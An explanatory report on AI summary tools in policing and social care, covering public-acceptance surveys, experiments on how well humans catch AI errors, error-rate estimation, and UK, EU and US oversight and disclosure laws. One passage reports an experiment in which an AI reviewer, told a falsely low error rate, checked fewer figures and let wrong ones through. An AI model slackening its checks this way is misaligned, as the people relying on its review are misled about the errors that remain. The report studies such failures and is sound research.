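The nearest tested comparison to AI summaries in policing is Magic Notes, a tool for social workers made by the British company Beam. It records a meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker corrects before it enters the case file. More than 100 councils have piloted it. The steps are much the same as those for a police interview, and the text can affect what happens to a vulnerable person.

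Nesta, a British innovation foundation, began with an Opinium survey of 2,050 UK adults, weighted to represent the population. In it, 28 per cent supported AI in policing and 29 per cent in social care, compared with 38 per cent in the National Health Service. Only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Asked what mattered more when deciding whether to introduce a tool, 46 per cent chose public support and 18 per cent chose saving money.

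Nesta held 18 workshops of about three and a half hours each in the autumn of 2025. The 137 participants included 101 people broadly reflective of the UK public and 36 people who were receiving social care. They learned how the AI tool Magic Notes worked, discussed its benefits and risks, and voted. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83 per cent of the public group felt positive about its use and 74 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among all participants, 89 per cent considered human oversight a necessary safeguard.

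Participants liked that the tool only transcribes and summarises, and makes no decisions about care. They worried most about inaccuracy, including the risk that social workers would check the summaries carefully at first and then become complacent, and they wanted managers to do spot checks. Consent was a central condition, and participants had reservations about using the tool at all in meetings with young people or victims of abuse. The reservation about victims matters for policing because interviews with victims of abuse are among the most important that officers conduct.

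The 83 per cent figure should be treated with caution. Only 13 per cent of the public group were satisfied with the current social care process, so almost any help may have looked attractive. Participants also saw pilot results in which 93 per cent of social workers valued the tool and wanted to keep it. Nesta hopes to make its assessment process a gold standard for public services, and the project's advisory group included a senior employee of Beam. These concerns don't make the result wrong, but a sceptic would want someone with no stake in the process to repeat it.

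People set similar conditions in Nesta's other pilot, on Consult, a government tool that analyses responses to public consultations. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* found that they were reassured because the task was narrow, humans stayed involved and AI made no final decisions. They also wanted more human checking for sensitive and local issues. In policing, that would mean checking a witness statement more closely than a handover note.

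### An experiment with and without human review

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested how much of the approval depends on the promise of human review, which workshops cannot show. They randomly gave 1,102 carers in England one of three stories about Alex, who has a long-term health condition and meets a social worker to discuss support. In one, the social worker types notes. In another, AI summarises a recording and the social worker reviews and corrects the summary. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

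The carers then said whether they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. The table shows net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of those statements.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, reviewed | AI summary, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
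| Treated Alex as a person rather than a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

When the carers judged whether the social worker had enough information, they found the AI summary about as acceptable as typed notes if a person had reviewed it. Without review, net agreement fell by 57 points. The groups differed only in the story they happened to receive, so this is the strongest evidence that public acceptance of AI summaries depends on a person checking them.

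But even when the social worker reviewed the summary carefully, people still thought the AI process was worse than typed notes at respecting Alex's privacy and treating Alex as a person. Part of the privacy gap may come from the recording, since the social worker who typed notes did not record the meeting. Police already record many encounters, so a police version of the experiment might find a smaller privacy gap.

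In the second story, the social worker made sure the summary was accurate and corrected it where necessary, so the carers were approving of effective checking. They did not judge a review in which someone skims the text or misses a plausible error, as a real officer may. An officer who signed a report without reading it would bring the process closer to the third story.

These findings from carers help interpret the responses to CENTRIC's scenario 1. That scenario included no human check, so some of the demand for independent oversight may have come from people who imagined something like the unreviewed summary. The comparison is limited because carers are not a cross-section of the public and a social care assessment cannot end in a conviction.

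### Which groups accept less?

An average can hide strong disagreement. *Safety, privacy, or both* reports on a study of 43 people in the UK, the Netherlands and Germany. The study used Q methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers group people with similar rankings. The researchers identified five distinct perspectives on police AI. The method identifies viewpoints but does not measure how common each one is in the population.

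For summaries, the most important comparison would be between people who trust the police to describe them fairly and people who do not. CENTRIC could make this comparison because it asked about ethnicity, trust in the police and whether people belonged to a group that the police discriminate against. About 11 per cent, or more than 1,100 people, said they belonged to such a group, which is easily enough for a separate estimate. The public report gives no results for these respondents, although CENTRIC offers breakdowns by ethnicity and other characteristics on request.

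In the report, regional support for AI did not seem to follow regional trust in the police. But in written comments, opponents of police AI often cited a lack of trust in the police, and some feared becoming "data rather than people". Both findings can be true because a region's average is weak evidence of why a particular person there objects.

A minority of participants in the London discussion groups felt strongly about racism in the Metropolitan Police, and one called the force "still institutionally racist". The Police Foundation concluded that technology was unlikely to improve trust among people with such concerns unless the force also showed strong governance, better vetting and credible independent scrutiny. Participants in Jorgensen's workshop feared that transcription errors would do the most harm to groups that are already disadvantaged, and the evidence on accents and dialects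 supports that concern.

Direct experience of a service may affect what people ask for more than whether they approve. In Nesta's workshops, 75 per cent of people receiving social care felt positive about Magic Notes, compared with 83 per cent of the general public, a difference that was not statistically significant in groups of that size. But the people receiving care were more likely to point out that handwritten notes were inaccurate too, and they wanted to help test and review the summaries. A victim who has already found mistakes in a handwritten police statement might take a similar view.

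There is less evidence from outside Britain. For *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, Guler, Kula and Boke surveyed 583 people in three northeastern US states and examined factors such as confidence in the police and knowledge of AI. They studied police AI in general, not the reports that American officers now draft with it. An Australian study with Queensland's police, described in Policing Insight's *Accepted but not trusted*, suggests that most people accept data-driven and AI-assisted police tools but far fewer trust the technology. British figures on support should therefore not be used to estimate American views of Draft One, especially as the two countries use the documents differently.

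### How 28, 61 and 83 per cent can all be right

Nesta found 28 per cent support for AI in policing a few months after CENTRIC had found 61.3 per cent. The gap probably reflects differences between the surveys more than a fall in support. CENTRIC's respondents answered a questionnaire about policing, while Nesta polled people about AI across several public services. Nesta's announcement does not give the exact question, but if people had to pick the services where they favoured AI, someone mildly in favour of police AI might not have picked policing. The 33-point gap between answers to two general questions is a good reason not to base policy on either result.

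In the same poll, according to Nesta's announcement, 41 per cent of people agreed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Peach, in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, describes the same 41 per cent as people who see it as "dangerous or unproven". The difference in wording matters because someone who thinks a tool is unproven might accept it after a good trial, but someone who thinks it is dangerous might not.

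Figures also change as people repeat them. In a presentation on police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee most forces in England and Wales, Nelson (2026) said that 61 per cent of the public "strongly support" police AI. CENTRIC put strong support at 18.9 per cent. Its wording does not make clear whether that is a share of everyone or only of supporters, in which case it would be about 12 per cent of everyone. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reported that 86 per cent thought Magic Notes could improve services, and attributed this to "a separate survey". The figure matches the result of a vote by 101 people at the end of Nesta's workshops.

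When people are asked about police use of AI in general, they have to imagine how it would be used, and many think of catching criminals. In CENTRIC's survey, 67.8 per cent thought AI would make police better at solving crimes, but only 37.2 per cent thought it would improve the protection of fundamental rights. When the question is about a specific tool, people consider its particular risks, such as a machine answering an emergency call, and support can be much lower than for AI in general.

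Deliberation also changes what people are judging. By the end of a Nesta workshop, they were voting on a named product with a limited task, a person checking its output and a list of safeguards they had just discussed. Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that ran the workshops, argues that such context turns people's fears into practical criticism. Nesta also found that taking part increased trust in public sector AI. But people may have become more positive because the organisers showed them encouraging pilot results and a developer that seemed to be listening. The workshops had no comparison group that heard a less favourable presentation, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes.

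On either reading, the approval applies to the tool as the organisers described it, with checks. A police force that adopted an AI summary tool and let the checks lapse could not claim the support of the people who voted for that version.

### The recurring conditions

The studies differ in how much enthusiasm they found for AI, but people's conditions are similar:

- A person checks and corrects the text before anyone relies on it, with closer checks for more sensitive material.
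- A person, and not the software, makes any decision about a suspect, victim or witness.
- The police remain responsible for mistakes and cannot blame the tool.
- A body independent of the police monitors how they use it.
- The police test the tool before deployment, including on the accents and dialects of the people it will record, and keep testing it afterwards.
- The police say openly where they use AI and what it does.
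- Victims and witnesses can refuse to have AI process their account, and those who refuse still get a proper service.

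## What makes human review of a summary meaningful?

People who accept AI-generated summaries usually expect someone to check them. The carers who approved of the reviewed summary about Alex had read that the social worker's check succeeded, but real checks can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. An officer can read every word of a draft and miss an error that doesn't look wrong. A meaningful review needs a reviewer who knows enough to find errors, has the source material and the time to use it, and has the authority to reject the text.

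### What each reviewer can check

| Reviewer | Can compare the text with | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who was at the event | Memory, notes and the recording | Invented actions, missing sights and smells | Small changes to what people said, errors that fit the officer's own impression |
| Supervisor who was not there | The recording, if the supervisor opens it | Contradictions, missing parts of the offence | Without the recording, plausible inventions and most omissions |
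| Colleague or prosecutor with only the summary | General knowledge | Absurd statements, obvious gaps | Almost any error that sounds plausible |

Only the officer who was there can notice that a draft based on audio leaves out a bruise or a smell of alcohol. But officers remember exact words poorly, and a draft can change what they do remember. On RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams argues that writing is a form of thinking and that officers who only review reports will probably recall less. Another guest, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn, worries that an officer might say under cross-examination that the AI wrote the report and the officer just signed it. Both are expert opinions, and neither guest cites a test on police officers.

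In England and Wales, the officer and the witness each have part of the knowledge needed to check an AI-drafted witness statement. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) describes a pilot in Hertfordshire in which officers interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video link. The software produced a draft statement two or three minutes after the interview, and the officer and the victim had to agree on the final text before the victim signed it. The officer could check the draft against the interview, but only the victim could check it against the event itself. The drafts contained words that witnesses don't normally use. A victim who has just described an assault may not want to dispute the wording, so her signature is weaker evidence of careful checking than it seems.

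A supervisor can review the report with fresh eyes, but has no memory of the event to compare it with. Adams and colleagues tested how much supervisors notice by asking 92 American officers, all sergeants or above, to judge 80 police reports. The officers had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. The ACLU says 20 of the reports came from Draft One, and the supervisors did not know which. Their guesses were no better than a coin flip.

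The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Adams estimates that using AI moved a report from the 50th percentile of perceived accuracy to about the 36th. Yet these doubts did not make the supervisors stricter with AI-assisted reports, as they approved only about 22 per cent of reports whether or not AI had helped write them. The ACLU finds some comfort in the ratings because they suggest that polished writing does not fool experienced managers. But the approval rate matters more to a defendant, because a supervisor's unspoken doubts do not stop a report from reaching the prosecutor.

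A supervisor can also watch the recording, but reading the report first may affect what they see. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, ran two experiments in which people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, a false report can make people remember things that were not in the footage. Watching the recording before reading the report would therefore be sensible, at least in serious cases.

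A colleague or prosecutor who has only the summary can judge whether it makes sense, but not whether it is true. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some American public defenders said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described AI legal research tools that gave reasonable-sounding answers and cited cases in support. The lawyer read the cases and found that they did not say what the tools claimed. A prosecutor who suspects a summary is wrong can similarly ask for the interview recording, but has no reason to suspect a summary whose errors are plausible.

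### What a British workshop proposed

The workshop where a participant warned that a transcript could be 95 per cent accurate and still get a confession wrong also discussed human oversight. The research project PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held it in November 2025. It lasted a day and a half and included a hackathon, in which participants tried out real systems on four tasks:

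- translating and transcribing an audio file from a suspect's phone
- transcribing an interview with a vulnerable victim
- summarising an officer's video of a public order incident
- answering questions about the case files for an officer taking over an investigation.

In the resulting policy brief, published in May 2026, Ogbonna and colleagues doubt that putting a "human in the loop" is enough. They call human oversight a fragile safeguard that depends on the system's design, the officer's workload and the limits of human attention. One participant asked, "Which human? When are they in the loop?" Another warned that an error passed to the next officer at a handover is "just going to persist".

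The brief recommends that the national centre PoliceAI and police forces set rules on which officers may use the tools, when, and what a proper check involves. Experienced officers should have access first, because they are more likely to know what to ask and what is missing. Other officers should build their skills before they rely on the software, and everyone should sometimes do the work without AI so they don't lose the ability.

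Developers should also add deliberate friction: features that make the user stop and think. For summaries of video, participants strongly preferred bullet points with time stamps to a polished narrative. One said that when people read, they "invent narratives" and infer things the text does not state. Time stamps also help the reader find the relevant part of the recording.

Ogbonna and colleagues want forces to study whether officers exercise the "final say" or just defer to the software. They warn that faster work may mean officers have stopped checking its output. The brief includes participants' opinions but not the number of errors they caught during the hackathon. Experiments on people checking AI output, mostly outside policing, are better evidence of which proposals might work.

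### How often do people miss AI errors?

The largest of these experiments was about greenhouse gas emissions, not crime. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables from the reports, with one figure to check for each. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

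Some participants only had to flag a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66). That trade-off would be bad for police, because accepting a false sentence can lead to a criminal charge, while rewording a correct one only wastes a little time.

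The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong row or column. When they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot an error, they caught only 31 per cent. The word "lunged" in the parking dispute is the harder kind of error, because an officer has to know why the word matters in law to notice it.

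People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This is a concern for any police force that fills a pilot with volunteers, since the officers who are keenest to try a tool may be the worst at checking it. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Showing people three wrong figures at the start did not make them more careful later, which suggests that a few examples of AI mistakes in a training course may not be enough.

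Doctors have also done badly at checking AI-written text. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors used AI drafts to reply to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 participants did not deal adequately with the errors. These figures imply that only about 20 doctors took part, but the task is close to police work, in which a busy professional has to correct a fluent draft before someone else relies on it.

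Some of the evidence is encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

Researchers disagree about how far expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias tested specialists on work that resembled their own, and three more studies of that kind found only weak bias. On this evidence, police officers should be less prone to it than the people in Beck's experiment.

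But in an experiment with radiologists, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The radiologists were doing work they specialise in, though real software may make fewer errors than the simulated system did.

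These results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Someone reading a mammogram has no answer to check it against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An officer can check a quotation by playing ten seconds of audio, but has no comparably quick way to check whether a summary gives a fair impression of an hour-long interview.

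### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Extra work can help or harm review, depending on where a developer adds it. In Beck's experiment, people who rejected a figure had to do extra work, and they became less willing to reject one. Police software has the same problem by default, because an officer can approve a draft by signing it but must find and rewrite a passage to correct it. A better design would make correction easy and approval harder, for example by asking the officer to confirm each key fact against the recording.

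Axon has a setting that makes officers change a minimum share of the words before approval. This adds work, but an officer can meet the minimum by swapping harmless words, so the percentage doesn't show that anyone checked the facts. Spearing found that actively searching for errors largely protected people's memories. That is better support for making review take more effort, though it doesn't show how many errors a working officer would correct.

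Research on legal work gives some direct support for including links to the source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt lawsuits met a list of requirements, using a tool that cited passages in the documents. Their accuracy rose by 6 per cent on average, and they worked faster. However, the documents contained few defects, so the study provides little evidence about whether citations help people catch rare and serious errors.

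That result supports the time stamps more than the bullet points, since none of these experiments compared bullet points with a narrative. A force also shouldn't judge a design by how much its officers like it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust summaries more and spend less time editing them. The experts may have checked the summaries more efficiently, or they may have checked them less.

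Time stamps also don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no time stamp. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype for this problem. A language model first lists the facts in the transcript, with the page and line where each appears. It then marks each fact as present in the summary, partly present or missing, and the reviewer decides what to add. The researchers tested the prototype on nine transcripts of sworn testimony, each about 3,760 lines long, but have not tested it with users. If the model overlooks a fact when it makes the list, the reviewer gets no warning.

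In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93, so different systems tend to miss different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, and officers would soon learn to ignore warnings from a police tool that produced many false alarms.

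The workshop's advice to give experienced officers access first also has partial support. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, but their accuracy still fell by almost half. University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026), by researchers who have worked with English forces, also says that AI works best when officers combine it with operational experience. But in Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that the software most helped officers who struggled to write statements, while experienced officers wrote better ones without it. Following the workshop's advice would therefore give the tool first to the officers who need it least. A force that gives it to officers who struggle with statements should have someone else check their work.

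The proposal that officers should sometimes work without AI is untested in this setting. People who never write statements could plausibly become worse at judging them. Ogbonna and colleagues cite research on the loss of skills in other kinds of work, but they cite no trial of whether occasional practice makes officers better at finding errors.

Stanley's idea of starting from the officer's own account may be more useful, though the workshop did not emphasise it. Adams suggests a version in which officers start with notes or a spoken account, let the software organise them, and then edit every sentence. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* recommends a similar two-step process, called clean reporting, for body-camera footage, to limit how much the footage can change the officer's account. Nobody has tested the whole procedure with AI-generated reports.

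Police could also tell reviewers how often the software makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how this information affected an AI reviewer checking business briefs with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react differently, but an optimistic sales claim could weaken their checks in the same way without anyone breaking a rule.

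### How many errors remain after review?

A police force can estimate what its review achieves with a simple formula. If officers approve *N* summaries, a share *e* of the first drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, then the number of approved summaries that still contain a serious error is:

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a force produces 10,000 summaries a year and 4 per cent of the drafts, or 400, contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faulty drafts, they miss 160. If they catch only a third, as the doctors answering patients' messages did, they miss about 267. If they catch about 88 per cent, as the people who corrected the speech-recognition notes did, they miss 48. Neither medical figure comes from police work, but the difference between them shows that a force can't just assume a value for *d*.

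The formula also shows why better software may not reduce the number of errors that reach a prosecutor. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 2 per cent. If reviewers still catch 60 per cent of the errors, only 80 get through. But if they come to trust the software and catch only 20 per cent, 160 get through, as before. The ACLU argues that the software makes mistakes just rarely enough to make people complacent.

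Lijo uses a mathematical model to suggest that the same thing could happen even if reviewers behave sensibly. In the model, a worker decides how long to check by weighing the time it takes against the consequences of missing an error. As the software improves, the worker checks for less time and lets through errors at the same rate as before, until the software is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten hours to deal with one that gets through, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong.

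Missing an error in a police summary can do harm that far outweighs ten hours' work, which is a reason to keep checking even very accurate software. The harm usually falls on a suspect or a witness, while the officer does the checking, so officers who consider only their own workload will check less than they should.

#### Planting errors

The imaginary force could estimate *d* by inserting 50 realistic errors into drafts from closed cases, mixing these with ordinary drafts in a test, and counting how many of the errors reviewers find. If they find 30, the estimate is 60 per cent. With only 50 errors, the true figure could plausibly be from about 46 to 72 per cent, so the force would expect roughly 110 to 215 faulty summaries to get through each year.

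The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Axon's sentence about highly trained squirrels shows whether an officer has looked at the draft, but an officer can delete it and still miss a misattributed statement. A useful test would include changed verbs, words attributed to the wrong person, and facts removed from the draft. It should also keep planted errors out of live case files, where an uncaught error could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. The drawback is that officers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift.

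#### Checking a sample

The force can avoid that problem by checking a random sample of real summaries after officers have approved them. Suppose an independent checker compares 500 approved summaries and their first drafts with the recordings. The checker finds serious errors in 20 drafts, and eight of those errors remain in the approved versions. Reviewers therefore caught 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent, and 1.6 per cent of approved summaries contain a serious error.

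This method needs the first drafts. EFF reports that a Draft One draft disappears when the officer closes the window. If so, a checker can count the errors that remain but not those the officer removed. The sample also needs to be large, because with only 20 faulty drafts, the true value of *d* could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent.

A clean sample can be misleading too. If a checker finds no serious errors in 100 approved summaries, the true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent, or nearly 300 faulty summaries a year for the imaginary force. In Lijo's example, it would take 352 consecutive error-free drafts to show with 95 per cent confidence that checking is no longer worthwhile.

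Hospitals already check samples of AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that AI produced during a two-month pilot. They looked for hallucinations, omissions, bias and material that should not have been in the note, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Police could use a similar scale and check a larger share of victim interview summaries than of handover notes. The results would still understate the errors, because checkers miss some too. Even the phonetically trained researchers who tested Whisper missed several at first.

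### What does the law count as human oversight?

The most detailed legal definition is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not bind British police. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information for a decision that a person will make.

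Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including police forces, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. Neither article sets a minimum review time or requires that the reviewer have the original recording, though a court could treat sufficient time and access to the recording as part of the necessary support.

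It is less clear whether these rules cover police summaries. The Act's list of high-risk uses in law enforcement includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess a person's risk of offending, or profile people during an investigation, but it does not mention summaries or report-writing. A tool that points out which witness seems unreliable would probably be covered, while one that only shortens an interview might not be.

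A tool in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk to people's rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The developer has to document the reasons for relying on this exception and cannot use it for a system that profiles people. A company could argue that a case summary only prepares material for the prosecutor's decision. The counterargument is that a summary can materially influence that decision by determining which facts the prosecutor sees, and the exception is not meant to cover tools with that influence.

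Police and suppliers can also avoid the rules for now because of when they take effect. Under the original Act, the rules would apply to law enforcement systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, a force in the EU that bought a new tool today would not yet have to comply. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

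The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the data protection rules for automated decisions by police and other law enforcement bodies. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. If such a decision has a serious adverse effect on someone, such as an adverse legal effect, that person is entitled to information about the decision and can challenge it, make representations and ask for a human to intervene.

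The Act does not specify how much checking makes human involvement meaningful. It requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require the person to look at the source material. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it would presumably not count as meaningfully involved, but a prosecutor who reads a three-page summary carefully, considers the legal tests and decides to charge almost certainly would.

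A summary that only informs a decision may therefore escape the safeguards. The decision with legal effect is the charge, and a person makes it. The legal test is whether that person was meaningfully involved, and their involvement can meet that test even if the software left out a fact that would have changed their mind.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may offer a way round this. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A defence lawyer could argue that a prosecutor who sees only an AI-generated summary draws strongly on it in the same way. But a summary does not recommend an outcome as a score does, and British courts do not have to follow the ruling.

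A legal duty to review also has limited value if nobody measures whether the review works. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines all the rules and guidelines on AI in New York's court system, which followed more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations. The rules call for careful review of AI-assisted documents by lawyers and for evidence such as error rates, but that evidence does not exist. Legal aid programmes are left to track their own error rates, and judges have to improvise tests. Police forces would be better placed than a small legal aid office to produce such figures, because they hold the recordings and handle enough cases to check a proper sample.

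## What must police disclose, and which records must they keep?

Police need to tell people when software writes summaries and keep records of what it did, including its first drafts. Without those drafts, nobody can measure how well officers correct the summaries, and people won't ask for a draft if they don't know that software wrote one. Who police tell, and when, depends on what each person needs the information for.

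### Four audiences

The general public needs to know which tools a force uses, which kinds of document it uses them for, and which safeguards are switched on. Residents, journalists and councillors can then object before a tool becomes routine. A page on the force's website is enough, since the public doesn't need details of individual cases.

A victim or witness needs to know sooner, before a recorded interview starts. The officer should explain that software will draft the statement, that the witness can correct it, and whether the witness can refuse its use. Someone who finds out afterwards has lost any chance to refuse. A victim who doesn't know that software wrote the draft may also hesitate to question an odd word, thinking the officer chose it on purpose.

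A supervisor, prosecutor or judge needs to know that a document contains AI-generated text, which program produced it, and ideally which passages it generated and where to find the recording. They can't be expected to work this out themselves, since the police supervisors in Adams's test did no better than chance at spotting AI-assisted reports.

The defence needs the most detail: the recording, the drafts and the logs. The prosecution has a legal duty to disclose relevant material to the accused, and a notice that police used AI does not fulfil it.

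No single notice could do all of this. A line at the foot of a report comes too late for the victim, and a prosecutor can't tell from a web page which of 40 documents in a file came from software. Neither gives a defence lawyer anything to compare with the recording.

### California's SB 524

California's Senate Bill 524 is the most detailed American law on the subject. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and organisations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it, according to *Law enforcement agencies* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 version.

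The law requires each police agency to have a policy on official reports written wholly or partly with AI. Such a report must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The final text allows this notice to appear either on every page or once in the body of the report, as long as the single notice is prominent and easy to see. People often describe the rule as requiring a notice on every page, as the July version did.

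The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct". This is stricter than the default declaration in Axon's Draft One, in which officers say they believe the report matches their recollection. The default also lacks the sentence California requires, so departments there have to write their own.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat a sentence in it as something the officer said, but can still ask why the officer kept or removed that sentence.

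The agency must also keep an audit trail for the same period. It must at least identify the person who used the AI and any footage that went into the report. The final law moved this duty from the program, where the July version had placed it, to the agency, so a police department has to make sure that the product it buys creates the required records.

Suppliers may not share, sell or otherwise use police information except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. A broad exception lets them access AI-processed data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy or carry out "system refinement", and a company could argue that this last category covers most product development.

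The law also covers only systems that draft report narratives from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings, or that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It might not apply if a Californian officer gave Copilot a transcript from an interview room, as the English officer did in the Gibson case, because no body-worn or vehicle camera would be involved. Even if it did apply, the minimum audit trail would not include the officer's instruction to Copilot, which was the most important fact in the Gibson case.

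Section 13663 sets no penalty and assigns no body to check compliance. The early evidence shows little about whether departments follow it, and nothing about whether those that use AI are keeping their first drafts. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is an order issued on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. It states that the department does not allow officers to write reports with generative AI, but that the law requires a policy anyway. Counting such policies would therefore show little about how many departments use the software. In Fresno, where police use Draft One, local public radio station KVPR (2025) found departments preparing for the law in October 2025. EFF, which supported the bill, said it would monitor compliance.

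### Utah's law and a failed attempt to extend it

Utah acted first, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, which took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers any police report "or other law enforcement record" written wholly or partly with generative AI, so it could apply to a case summary or handover note that California's law would not cover. The document must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy.

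Utah's law covers more documents than California's but requires less evidence about each one. Police in Utah do not have to keep a first draft or an audit trail, or name the program in the document. A reader learns that software was involved, but if the report is wrong, the police may have no record of how the mistake got there.

A second Utah bill would have given the general public more information. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police agencies to publish their AI policies, list the AI technology they use, and update this information within 30 days of any change. Agencies would also have had to publish which safeguards each product offered and whether officers could turn them off. The bill's examples of safeguards closely match Draft One's settings: a minimum amount of editing, deliberate errors in the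 draft, a notice of AI use, and limits on the types of crime.

That information would be useful because two departments can set up the same product very differently. One might require officers to change 40 per cent of the words and block reports on felonies, while the other might do neither. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the state Senate passed the bill in February 2026 with no votes against, but it died in the House on 6 March.

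An existing California rule partly fills this gap. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, local police must post their current policies and training materials online if the public could obtain them through a records request. This should make the policies required by SB 524 public, although departments do not have to include in them how they have configured their software.

Neither state requires an officer to tell a witness that software will process what they say, so both American laws fall short of the notice and consent that participants in the British workshop on racial bias asked for. More general AI laws may not require such notice either. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, a report by the US research organisation CNA, say that Texas requires government agencies to notify people who are interacting with an AI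 system instead of a human. A witness talking to an officer is interacting with a human, even if software later writes up the conversation.

### EFF's investigation of Draft One

Many of California's rules respond to problems that EFF (2025) described while SB 524 was still before the legislature. EFF obtained reports, emails, contracts, policies and software settings through public records requests to police agencies that used Draft One. It concluded that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer.

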